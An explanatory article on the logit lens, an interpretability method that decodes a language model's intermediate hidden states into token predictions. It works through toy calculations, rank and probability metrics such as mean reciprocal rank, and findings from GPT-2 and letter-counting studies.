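# The logit lens: reading intermediate predictions across a network's layers and during training

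## How an intermediate state can be read as a list of words

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. A language model usually passes text through a stack of layers and predicts the next word only after the last layer. The lens applies that final prediction step early. It takes the numbers the model has computed after, say, layer 12 of 48, converts them the same way the model converts its final ones, and produces a ranked list of words. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, have since used it to investigate at which layer an answer forms and whether a model goes through intermediate steps to reach it. The method takes little compute and its output is easy to read, but that readability can mislead,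 because a word can rank high on the list without affecting what the model does next.

### From text to scores

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts explore a model's internals. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of possible tokens, and GPT-2, the model nostalgebraist studied, has 50,257. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and the layers then update that vector one after another. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state.

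Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Attention moves information between positions, letting the state at each token draw on itself and the states at earlier tokens, but not later ones. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and feed-forward blocks as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

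The important detail for the lens is that each of these parts adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Every position therefore carries a running sum, called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the stream to a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer removes it.

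After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The model then multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the vector is that token's score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum after exponentiation. The model does this at every position, so a ten-token prompt yields ten next-token predictions, though a chat user sees the effect of only the last one.

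### The lens and a worked example

Write h for a hidden state. The model's own prediction is softmax(W_U norm(h)) with h taken after the last layer. The logit lens is the same formula with h taken from any layer and any position:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens requires no training and leaves the model unchanged. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the same formula starting from the model's final state. They write that state as h plus the updates from all the remaining layers, then set those updates to zero. A lens readout is therefore the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing. The model doesn't perform this computation in a real run, and the readout is meaningful only to the extent that earlier layers already store information in the coordinates the output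 matrix uses. GPT-2's layers largely do this, and researchers have built learned corrections for models whose layers do not.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, hidden states of two numbers, and no normalization. The state after some middle layer is (0.2, 0.8). The unembedding row for Paris is (1, 0), so its logit is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Rome and −1.0 for "the". The exponentials of these logits are 1.22, 2.23 and 0.37, which sum to about 3.81, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. A later layer adds (1.5, 0), and the state becomes (1.7, 0.8).

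| Token | Row of W_U | Logit before | Probability before | Logit added | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 32% | +1.5 | 1.7 | 70% |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 58% | 0 | 0.8 | 29% |
| the | (−1, −1) | −1.0 | 10% | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1% |

Read through the lens, the top word changes from Rome to Paris between the two layers.

### What one layer adds

The "logit added" column comes from decoding the later layer's output by itself. This works because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then summing. If e is the embedding and u_1, u_2 and so on are the outputs of successive layers, then

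h_L = e + u_1 + … + u_L

W_U h_L = W_U e + W_U u_1 + … + W_U u_L

The course notes *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) describe this as moving the unembedding matrix inside the sum. Normalization aside, the lens logits at layer L are the sum of the contributions from the embedding and every layer up to L at that position. Direct logit attribution takes a single term from this sum, W_U u_l for layer l, or the corresponding term for one attention head. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the lens as reading a level and attribution as reading an increment.

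The increments add up in logits but not in probabilities. In the toy model, the later layer added zero to Rome's logit, yet Rome's probability halved because softmax makes all tokens share one total. The effect of an increment also depends on the state it is added to. The same +1.5 for Paris, added to a state of (5, 0) where Paris is already at 99.3 percent, would raise its probability by only half a percentage point. To get a split that adds up in probabilities, Nguyen assigns each chosen layer the change in lens probability since the previous chosen layer. These changes can be negative. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered a question about Vietnam's capital, the layers up to 12 raised the probability of the token "capital" by 0.96, layer 14 lowered it by 0.08, and layer 15 restored it. Nguyen acknowledges that this method leaves out whatever a layer contributes through later layers.

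Normalization complicates the sum too, since the scaling factor depends on the whole vector. The usual remedy is to compute the factor once, from the complete final state, and divide every contribution by it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this method to account exactly for the gap between two candidate answers' logits. In a Qwen model, 14 attention heads carried half of the direct swing, and it took 46 to reach 80 percent. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) also holds the factor fixed, and in one worked case its contributions came within 0.04 of a true gap of 4.31 logits. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give a formula for direct logit attribution that normalizes one layer's output by itself, so the parts no longer sum to the whole. In the toy example, with the common root-mean-square normalization (divide a vector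 by the square root of the mean of its squared entries), the final logit for Paris is 1.28. Under a shared factor, the earlier state supplies 0.15 of that and the later layer 1.13. Normalized separately, they supply 0.34 and 1.41, which sum to 1.75.

A more serious objection to decoding components in isolation is that *W_U u_l* captures only the direct path from a layer to the output, while many components work mainly by supplying input to later ones. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates transformers into readable programs, gives the example of a feed-forward block whose output reaches the prediction through an attention head in the next layer. The right procedure in that case is to multiply the block's output by that head's matrix before decoding it. Decoding the output directly picks up a side effect, and the paper calls the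 resulting interpretations illusory. Other components influence where later heads attend, and that influence need not correspond to any word.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared decoded neuron outputs with the direct effects it measured by intervening on the path from neuron to output, and found that the two differed only in magnitude. This supports decoding as a measure of the direct path but does not address the objection about indirect paths. The same paper uses "logit lens" for the decoding of single components, whereas *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) treats direct logit attribution as an extension of the lens. The term "logit lens" is clearest when it refers to decoding a whole hidden state.

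### What the words on the list can be

A lens readout often shows an early draft of the model's next-token prediction. But in BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers, the top word was often the input token, the one the model had just received.

A readout can also contain words that are neither in the input nor likely to come next. For example, in a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower stands, Lincroft and colleagues decoded the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" and found France in first place and Paris in third. These words look like information about the tower that the model has retrieved for later use, but they could also be associations that later layers don't use. The readout alone doesn't show what role a word plays, so anyone who calls a word an intermediate result needs at least to check it against the input token and the model's actual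 prediction at that position.

The list is also incomplete. The original post warned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". The list consists of single tokens, so a name that the tokenizer splits into four pieces can appear only as a fragment. A hidden state may also hold information that does not align with any row of the unembedding matrix.

An older way to find information in hidden states is to train a probe, a small classifier (in the simplest case a matrix and an offset) that learns from labelled examples to predict a property of the input, such as part of speech or sentiment, from the hidden state. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses* that this means training a separate probe for each layer and fixing the set of labels in advance. The logit lens uses the whole vocabulary as its labels and the model's own output matrix as its classifier, so it can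 reveal a word that nobody thought to look for. A standard worry about probes is that a flexible enough classifier may learn to work out the property itself from loosely related features. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it has no parameters to fit. However, a probe can find information that the output matrix does not pick up, so failing to find something with the lens is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

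Neither method shows that the model uses a decoded token. Barez and colleagues stress that such a token is at most information that one can recover from a state, and that this information may be left over from earlier processing. A token is decodable if it ranks at or near the top of a lens readout, regardless of what the model does with it.

### Questions with a hidden middle step

The difference between what can be decoded from a state and what the model uses matters most for questions that take two steps. One example, from Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, is "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Answering it requires knowing that the animal is a spider and that spiders have eight legs. Researchers call this a two-hop query and write it (h, r1, r2), where h is webs, r1 is the relation "animal that spins", and r2 is "number of legs". The first fact is (h, r1, b) and the second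 is (b, r2, t), where b is the bridge entity, spider, and t is the answer, eight. The bridge entity appears in neither the question nor the answer, so if "spider" is the top word in a middle layer's readout, the model has not simply copied it from the text.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in the transformer it studied, the bridge entity b had a high probability at the position of r1 by layer 5. We write S[5, r1] for the hidden state after layer 5 at the token r1. However, if a model has also learned single facts as sequences of the form h, r1, b, then b is the correct next token after r1, and the readout does not show whether b is a step towards t or an ordinary next-token prediction.

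Researchers also apply the lens across training. They take a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and read each one with its own unembedding matrix to see when a bridge entity becomes decodable. They can then compare that point with when the model starts to answer two-hop queries correctly. The comparison shows which happened first, but not whether one caused the other.

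Testing for use takes an intervention, and the usual one is activation patching: replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run, and see what changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to Paris, "The Colosseum is in" to Rome. One runs the first prompt and stores its hidden states, runs the second normally, and then runs the second again with a single state swapped for the stored one. If the output moves towards Paris, that state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If nothing happens, the relevant information was somewhere else. Van Duijn and colleagues score the result as

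effect = (P_patched − P_target) / (P_source − P_target)

where each P is the probability of Paris in the run named. If Paris has probability 0.9 in the Eiffel Tower run, 0.1 in the Colosseum run and 0.7 after the patch, the effect is 0.75.

When Lincroft and colleagues patched the layer-20 state at "Tower", for which the lens ranked France first and Paris third, into the Colosseum prompt, the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris. This shows that the state affects the answer, but not that its readable part caused the change, because the patch carried over the entire vector, including everything the lens cannot display. Barez and colleagues describe a finer version of the method, for probes, that swaps only the component of the state along a chosen direction.

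## Probability, rank and mean reciprocal rank: what each measure captures

A researcher can inspect a single lens readout by eye, but following a bridge entity over hundreds of prompts, several layers and a series of checkpoints requires one number per readout and a way to average it. The usual choices are the probability the lens gives the target token and the token's rank by probability, where 1 is the highest. The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same hidden states, and the most common average of ranks, mean reciprocal rank, needs some care.

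### Mean reciprocal rank

A target's reciprocal rank is 1 divided by its rank: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.1 for tenth. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over n examples, where r_i is the target's rank in example i:

MRR = (1/n) × (1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + … + 1/r_n)

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. An early use was in the 1999 *Question Answering Track* of TREC, a series of evaluations organized by the US standards institute NIST. The track set 200 factual questions, let each system return up to five ranked answers per question, and scored the systems by MRR. A system got 0 on a question if none of its answers was right. A lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so the target always scores above 0.

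Suppose a bridge entity ranks 1, 2, 10 and 500 in four readouts. The reciprocals sum to 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.002 = 1.602, so the MRR is 0.40. Moving the entity from rank 2 to rank 1 in the second readout would add 0.125 to the MRR. Moving it from rank 500 to rank 50 in the last readout would add less than 0.005.

The table compares these four ranks with two other cases that both have an MRR of about 0.5. In one, every target is at rank 2. In the other, half the targets are at rank 1 and half at rank 1,000.

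| Measure | Question | Ranks 1, 2, 10, 500 | All at rank 2 | Half at 1, half at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | How near the top are the targets, counting first place most? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top-1 success | How often is the target the top word? | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Recall at 10 | How often is the target among the top ten? | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Median reciprocal rank | How does the middle example score? | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
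| Mean rank | How far down the list is the target on average? | 128 | 2 | 500.5 |
| Geometric mean rank | By what factor does the target typically miss first place? | 10 | 2 | 32 |

The last two columns describe models that differ greatly for someone studying intermediate steps. The bridge entity is always just below the top in one model, perhaps behind an ordinary next-token guess, while in the other it is at the top half the time and doesn't show up otherwise. An MRR curve should therefore come with the distribution of ranks, or at least with top-1 success and recall at one or two larger cutoffs. The interactive display in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on a corrected version of the lens, avoids averaging by showing a chosen token's rank at every layer and position of a prompt.

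The median doesn't solve the problem. With an even split, it falls midway between 1 and 0.001. One more success would raise it to 1, and one more failure would lower it to 0.001. The median can also miss changes in a minority of examples. If 40 percent of targets moved from rank 1,000 to rank 1 during training and the rest stayed at 1,000, the median would not change.

### Recall at k and pass@k

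Recall at k is the share of targets that rank k or better. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) call it hits at k in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, a study of programs that fill in missing facts in a database. They consider it less suitable for comparing models because a target that misses the cutoff by one place counts the same as one that misses it by thousands.

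MRR contains the recall at every cutoff:

MRR = recall at 1 × 1/2 + recall at 2 × 1/6 + recall at 3 × 1/12 + …

where the weight at cutoff k is 1/(k(k + 1)). The formula works because the weights from cutoff r onwards add up to exactly 1/r. Half the weight falls on top-1 success and 91 percent on the first ten cutoffs, so MRR is close to a top-1 score that gives partial credit for near misses.

Pass@k comes from code generation, where it is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes its tests. For a single readout with one target, the top k entries take the place of the samples, and pass@k equals recall at k. The two measures differ if a study counts a pass whenever the target enters the top k at any of several layers or positions. This is useful for testing whether a word ever ranks near the top, but it makes chance hits more likely. If lists of 50,257 tokens are randomly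 ordered, a target has a 0.02 percent chance of being in the top ten of one readout, and up to a 2 percent chance for at least one of 100 readouts.

Using the area under a pass@k curve avoids having to choose k, but the result depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If k is spaced evenly from 1 to the vocabulary size, the area gives the same information as the mean rank, and most of it comes from cutoffs in the thousands, which are more tokens than anyone would read through. If the axis is logarithmic and ends at a cutoff K, a target at rank r ≤ K contributes 1 − ln r / ln K. The area then corresponds to the geometric mean rank, so moving from rank 1,000 to 100 counts as much as moving from 10 to 1.

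### The dispute over averaging reciprocal ranks

Retrieval researchers disagree about whether MRR is a legitimate average. *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2017) lists the use of MRR as the first mistake. In Fuhr's example, system A ranks the right document 1st, 2nd and 4th for three queries, and system B ranks it 2nd for all three. A has the better MRR, 0.58 against 0.50, but the worse mean rank, 2.33 against 2.

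Fuhr's main objection is that reciprocal ranks don't form an interval scale, on which equal differences in score stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The score drops by half a point between rank 1 and rank 2, and by the same amount between rank 2 and infinity. Fuhr argues that taking a mean requires an interval scale, and reciprocal ranks give only an order, so a researcher may take their median but not their mean. Fuhr recommends averaging the ranks themselves. ECIR's *Checking Methodology*, a guideline for reviewers at a European retrieval conference, repeats the objection and adds that 30 percent of t-tests on MRR give a different outcome when it is replaced with a proper scale.

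Sakai replied in 2020 that averaging reciprocal ranks is legitimate and that Fuhr's rules were too prescriptive. Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, defends the same position. If professors of four grades earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week, their average salary is meaningful even though the steps are uneven and there is no "average professor". In the same way, MRR averages the scores given to result lists, not the lists themselves. The scores need an external justification, which for reciprocal rank would be that a searcher values a first relevant result at rank d only 1/d as much as one at rank 1. Moffat also argues that spacing the scores evenly substitutes a different model of the user. On that view, if a t-test's outcome changes after the substitution, it is because the two tests compare different things. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to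 Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, object that Moffat reduces their work to a verdict on which measures to use, when they aimed to lay foundations for experimental method.

Moffat seems right about the arithmetic, but the defence applies only partly to the lens, because a lens readout has no searcher. Later layers work on the hidden state and don't use the ranked list, so counting a bridge entity at rank 1 exactly twice as much as one at rank 2 is a convention. A rise in MRR from 0.2 to 0.4 shows that targets have moved towards the top of the ranking, but not that the entity has become twice as available to the model.

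Fuhr's alternative, the mean rank, works worse on lists this long because a few bad cases dominate it. With 99 targets at rank 1 and one at rank 50,000, the mean rank is 501. Hoyt and colleagues propose the geometric mean as a compromise between the mean rank and MRR, which depends mostly on the top places.

### What ranks leave out

Any increasing transformation of the logits leaves every rank, and therefore MRR, unchanged. For example, if three tokens have logits of 3, 2 and 1, the top token has a probability of 67 percent. Dividing all three logits by ten lowers this to 37 percent, barely above an even split, but the ranks stay the same. A target at rank 2 may be almost as probable as the top token or have a probability of one in a million.

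Averaging the target's probability across prompts can favor different layers depending on whether one takes logs first. Suppose a target has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 in two prompts at one layer, and 0.3 in both at another. The first layer has the higher mean probability (0.45 against 0.30), but the second has the higher mean log probability (−1.2 against −4.7). A few confident readouts can raise the mean probability even when the target's probability is tiny in other prompts, whereas taking logs gives those tiny probabilities much more weight.

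Probabilities also depend on every other token in the vocabulary. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, ran into this while studying how language models count letters in words, a task whose answers were nearly always 1, 2 or 3. They used two measures:

logit difference = logit of the correct count − mean logit of the two likeliest wrong tokens

probability gap = probability of the model's actual answer − probability of the correct one

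The logit difference shows whether a layer favours the right answer over its rivals. It stays the same if every logit increases by the same amount, and like a single logit, it can be split into contributions from separate components. The probability gap shows how much less probable the correct answer is than the one the model gives. Datta and colleagues chose the logit difference for activation patching because a token's probability shrinks quickly once it drops out of the top predictions, which they found made probabilities a noisy measure of how much a patch restores.

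Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole readout with the model's final output. It takes the final probability p and the lens probability q of each token and sums p × ln(p/q) over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions match. In the toy model of Paris, Rome and "the", the readout before the last layer has a KL divergence of 0.33 from the final one. KL divergence needs no target word, which makes it useful for measuring how early a prediction settles or how closely a lens approximates the rest of the network. It is poorly suited to studying intermediate steps because the bridge entity is not part of the answer, so a layer that shows it clearly may score worse than one that shows nothing in particular.

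### The chance level

An MRR of 0.01 looks like nothing, but it can be well above chance. If a target is equally likely to land on any of N ranks, each rank has probability 1/N, and the expected reciprocal rank is

(1/N) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) = H_N / N

where H_N, the sum in brackets, is the N-th harmonic number. For large N it is close to ln N + 0.577.

| Candidates N | H_N | Chance MRR |
|---|---|---|
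| 3 | 1.83 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 0.052 |
| 2,200 | 8.27 | 0.0038 |
| 50,257 (GPT-2) | 11.40 | 0.0002 |

The row for 2,200 matches an artificial vocabulary of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses this vocabulary and tracks the MRR of a bridge entity across training.

The same reasoning applies to ties, which are common when software stores logits at low precision. *Learning the Past from the Future* (2026), a study of networks whose links form over time, gives a tied target the average reciprocal rank over the ranks its tied group occupies. A target tied with one rival for first place scores (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. If all N candidates tie, the target scores (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N)/N. If the target were always given the best rank in its group, this uninformative readout would get a perfect score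 of 1.

Because chance depends on N, raw MRRs from lists of different lengths are not comparable. Hoyt and colleagues correct for this by rescaling so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

adjusted MRR = (MRR − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for the number of candidates lowers an MRR of 0.50 among ten candidates to 0.29, but leaves a raw MRR of 0.29 over GPT-2's vocabulary almost unchanged. In a test of four models on databases of between 14 and about 40,000 entities, one model's raw score was higher on the smallest database than on a larger one, but its corrected score was higher on the larger one.

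They also propose a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a result and chance. With 300 prompts and 2,200 candidates, one standard deviation of the MRR is about 0.0016, so an MRR of 0.01 is four standard deviations above chance. This z-score overstates the evidence because reciprocal ranks are very skewed. Two first places by chance among the 300 prompts would bring the MRR to about 0.01, and two or more occur in roughly one random trial in 120. Even a result safely above chance may come from a few successes among hundreds of readouts where the target ranks far from the top.

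### Choices that move a rank

The final normalization affects ranks and probabilities differently. LayerNorm, a common form, subtracts the vector's mean, rescales the vector, multiplies it by learned weights called the gain, and adds a learned bias. Many newer models use root-mean-square normalization, which skips the subtraction and usually has no bias. Dividing a whole vector by one positive number changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. In the toy model, root-mean-square scaling of the middle state (0.2, 0.8) raises Rome's probability from 58 to 71 percent and leaves it in first place.

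The gain can change the order. A gain of 5 on the first coordinate turns (0.2, 0.8) into (1.0, 0.8), which puts Paris ahead of Rome. Wang and colleagues apply the final normalization to every state they decode, whereas Datta and colleagues apply the one for the state's own place in the network, which may have a different gain. Some software folds the gain and bias into the unembedding matrix beforehand, so applying them again would count them twice.

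The bias adds the same vector to every state, which shifts each token's logit by a fixed amount for every prompt and layer. Training tends to reward a preference for frequent tokens, since guessing by frequency beats guessing at random, and the bias is one place where a model can store that preference. If it does, words like "the" rank higher in every readout and rare names rank lower, most visibly where the state itself doesn't strongly favor any token. The uniform chance level is then the wrong baseline, because a common target will beat it and a rare one will fall short even when the prompt is unrelated to either. A better baseline is the same target's rank in readouts from unrelated prompts.

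Reciprocal rank also depends on which tokens are ranked. Suppose a bridge entity is at rank 40 in the full vocabulary, behind 38 function words and one other entity. Its reciprocal rank is 0.025, but among entities alone it is second and scores 0.5. The full ranking shows whether someone reading the list would notice the word, and the restricted one shows which entity ranks highest, even if none has a high probability. Ranking fewer tokens also raises the score expected by chance. For Wang and colleagues' vocabulary, dropping the 200 relations would raise it only from 0.0038 to 0.0041, but in a model with 50,257 tokens, ranking only ten raises it more than a thousandfold.

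A name that spans several tokens has no single rank. The usual solution is to score its first token, because a model would have to produce that token next to write the name. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) do this with log probability in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* But the first token can be ambiguous: a high rank for "San" fits San Francisco, San Diego and San Marino equally well, and a first piece of two or three letters may fit hundreds of words. Many tokenizers also have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a preceding space. Taking the better rank of the two variants is reasonable, but it nearly doubles the chance level. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by giving every entity and relation its own token, and they report that their results hold under other tokenizations too.

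## GPT-2: the first layer-by-layer readings

In *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the lens, nostalgebraist applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1,558 million parameters and 48 layers. The test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and included the words "we train GPT-3, an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters". GPT-2 is older than that paper, so it could not have memorized the text.

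For 20 consecutive tokens, nostalgebraist plotted the readout's top word at every second layer, along with the rank of the model's final choice and the KL divergence between the readout and the final output. According to the post, nostalgebraist normalized the states but did not apply the normalization's learned gain and bias, so the plots differ slightly from what the lens formula given earlier would produce.

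### From nonsense to a guess

In the lowest layers, the top word was often unrelated to the text, such as "Garland". Somewhat later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and the guesses then improved. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and a later one was the correct "oregressive". Later guesses were not always better. After "175", the guess changed from "million" to a comma, but the text has "billion".

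The rank plot showed that the model's final prediction was usually near the top of the list by the middle layers, even where it was not yet first. Because the plot tracks that prediction rather than the correct token, the curve has to end at rank 1, just as the KL divergence has to end at 0. The finding is how early they get close. The plot can't show whether the correct token ranked first in an earlier layer and was replaced in a later one.

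Twenty positions in one passage are also weak evidence for a general pattern. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues tested the pattern in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), using the same GPT-2 and three other models on Wikipedia text cut off at random points. They mainly used the tuned lens, which applies a correction learned for each layer before decoding that layer's state. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the first layer's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80 percent of those early guesses.

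The plain logit lens gave very different results for the early layers. Most of its top words there were tokens outside the thousand most common, and such tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the logit lens fails to decode these states, which would explain "Garland". If so, the nonsense stage probably comes from the lens rather than from GPT-2's processing.

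The common words in the tuned lens also need careful interpretation. If a state held nothing the learned correction could use, the correction would do best to output each word's overall frequency, and the model would appear to be predicting "the". Gupta and colleagues retrained the correction with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most frequent top word in early layers. Overtraining on common words is therefore an unlikely cause, but the prediction could still come from either the model or the correction.

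They also ran a test that doesn't depend on a lens. They patched a hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", into a multiple-choice question with answers A to D. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the layer where the valid options first filled the tuned lens's top ranks was a good predictor of that depth. The prediction failed in Llama3-8B, where words such as "neutral" stayed among the top candidates. In the other three models, at least, the lens readout tracked a real change in how the hidden state could affect the model's answer.

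### Where the input word goes

Before any layer has run, the lens returns the input token because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The KL plot showed that after one layer, the readout was already more like the final output, 47 layers later, than like the input. Nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from input to output, but concluded from the plot that GPT-2 converts each token into a prediction almost immediately.

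Commenters objected that KL divergence is not a distance. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. From an even split between two words to a 99-to-1 split it is 1.61, and in the other direction it is 0.64. It also violates the triangle inequality, so the divergences through an intermediate distribution can add up to less than the direct divergence. A readout can therefore move sharply closer to the output without moving equally far from the input.

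Nostalgebraist also plotted each layer's divergence from the input. The input puts nearly all its probability on one token, so this divergence is roughly −ln of the probability that the lens gives that token. These plots still showed a jump after the first layer, but a much smaller one. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, whereas a token that had vanished would rank in the tens of thousands. The ranks depended on context, and those of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across the layers.

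Another test prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked poorly in the readout until the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the input token kept an unusually good rank through the later layers. Nostalgebraist guessed that GPT-2 preserves rare words so that it can copy them later, but noted that "G" and "PT" faded at their first appearance in the GPT-3 passage. The model had kept enough information to copy "plasma", even though the lens showed little sign of the word before the last few layers at the position where the model predicted it.

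Another commenter pointed to a paper that had used nearly the same technique a few months earlier. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, applied the output layer of BERT, a model that learns to restore masked words in a sentence, to each of its hidden layers. In most of the models they tested, the intermediate layers gave back the input word at more than 80 percent of positions, the opposite of the GPT-2 result. In both cases, the readout leans towards what the model has learned to output at that position. The difference most likely comes from the training target, since BERT's correct output at a visible word is that word and GPT-2's is the next one.

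### Why one matrix can read every layer

A network can compute a prediction without its middle layers being readable. Nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the state at each layer before doing anything else. In the toy model of Paris, Rome and "the", the middle state was (0.2, 0.8), and the lens ranked Rome first. A quarter turn changes the state to (−0.8, 0.2). The logits become −0.8 for Paris, 0.2 for Rome and 0.6 for "the", so the lens ranks "the" first. The rotation destroys no information, so a later layer built for the rotated state could still produce the same final answer.

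The post gives two reasons why GPT-2's layers share a basis (one set of coordinates) and adjust the state a little at a time. The first is the residual connection. Each layer adds to the running sum, so the coordinates stay the same by default, and a layer could rotate the state only by cancelling the old vector and writing a new one. The second is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights during training and so favors many small changes over one large one. If the size of a weight stands for the size of the change it makes, a single step of 1.5 has a penalty of 1.5² = 2.25, while ten steps of 0.15 have a total penalty of 10 × 0.15² = 0.225.

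Researchers working on model compression have since built the rotated model. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that applying one rotation to the embedding, every layer and the unembedding doesn't change the output of a transformer that uses root-mean-square normalization. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't affect the normalization. The lens's readings wouldn't change either, since the unembedding matrix is rotated along with the states.

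Using a different rotation at each layer is harder, because the running sum would then add vectors written in different coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into every residual connection to translate from one rotation to the next. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, which supports the first half of nostalgebraist's explanation. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted separate rotations because the states varied most along different directions at different layers. Layers that share a basis therefore don't necessarily use the same directions equally.

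The explanation describes only a tendency, since the logit lens fails on GPT-Neo, which also has residual connections. Kao and colleagues had a similar doubt about BERT, because the base and large versions both have residual connections and normalization, but the lens recovered far fewer input words from the large one, especially in its early layers. Nostalgebraist also thought that small, steady changes fitted badly with the jump after the first layer. A commenter sensibly replied that the embedding has only one word to predict from, whereas the first layer can draw on all the words before it as well. The largest single improvement should therefore come at the first layer.

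### Letter counting: a correct answer that does not reach the output

Datta and colleagues found a task where models work out the right answer partway through their layers but often fail to give it, so later layers do more than refine earlier guesses. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the base models scored close to the 33 percent expected by chance. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, and Llama spread its answers about evenly.

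The count was nevertheless present in the hidden states. Datta and colleagues trained linear probes for each letter, which recovered the count at the word's last token with more than 80 percent accuracy in most layers. The probes worked on words outside their training data, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, and stayed below 80 percent in every layer, so some of the information was lost between the word and the answer position.

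To see what happened next, they applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model got wrong and tracked the probability gap between the model's answer and the correct one. The gap widened sharply at the end of the network:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, second-to-last layer | about 4 points | negligible |
| Attention, last layer | about 9 points | about 0.2 points |
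| Feed-forward block, last layer | about 8 points | about 7.5 points |

Datta and colleagues conclude that a few late components suppress the correct answer. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern.

The lens data alone don't establish this. Because the sample contains only wrong answers, the gap has to be positive at the end. A gap near zero in earlier layers could mean that the two answers were about equally likely, or that neither had any noticeable probability yet. In the second case, the last layers would be settling on a wrong answer without overriding a right one. The probes don't resolve this either, because they are most accurate at a different position and may read the count from directions that the unembedding matrix ignores.

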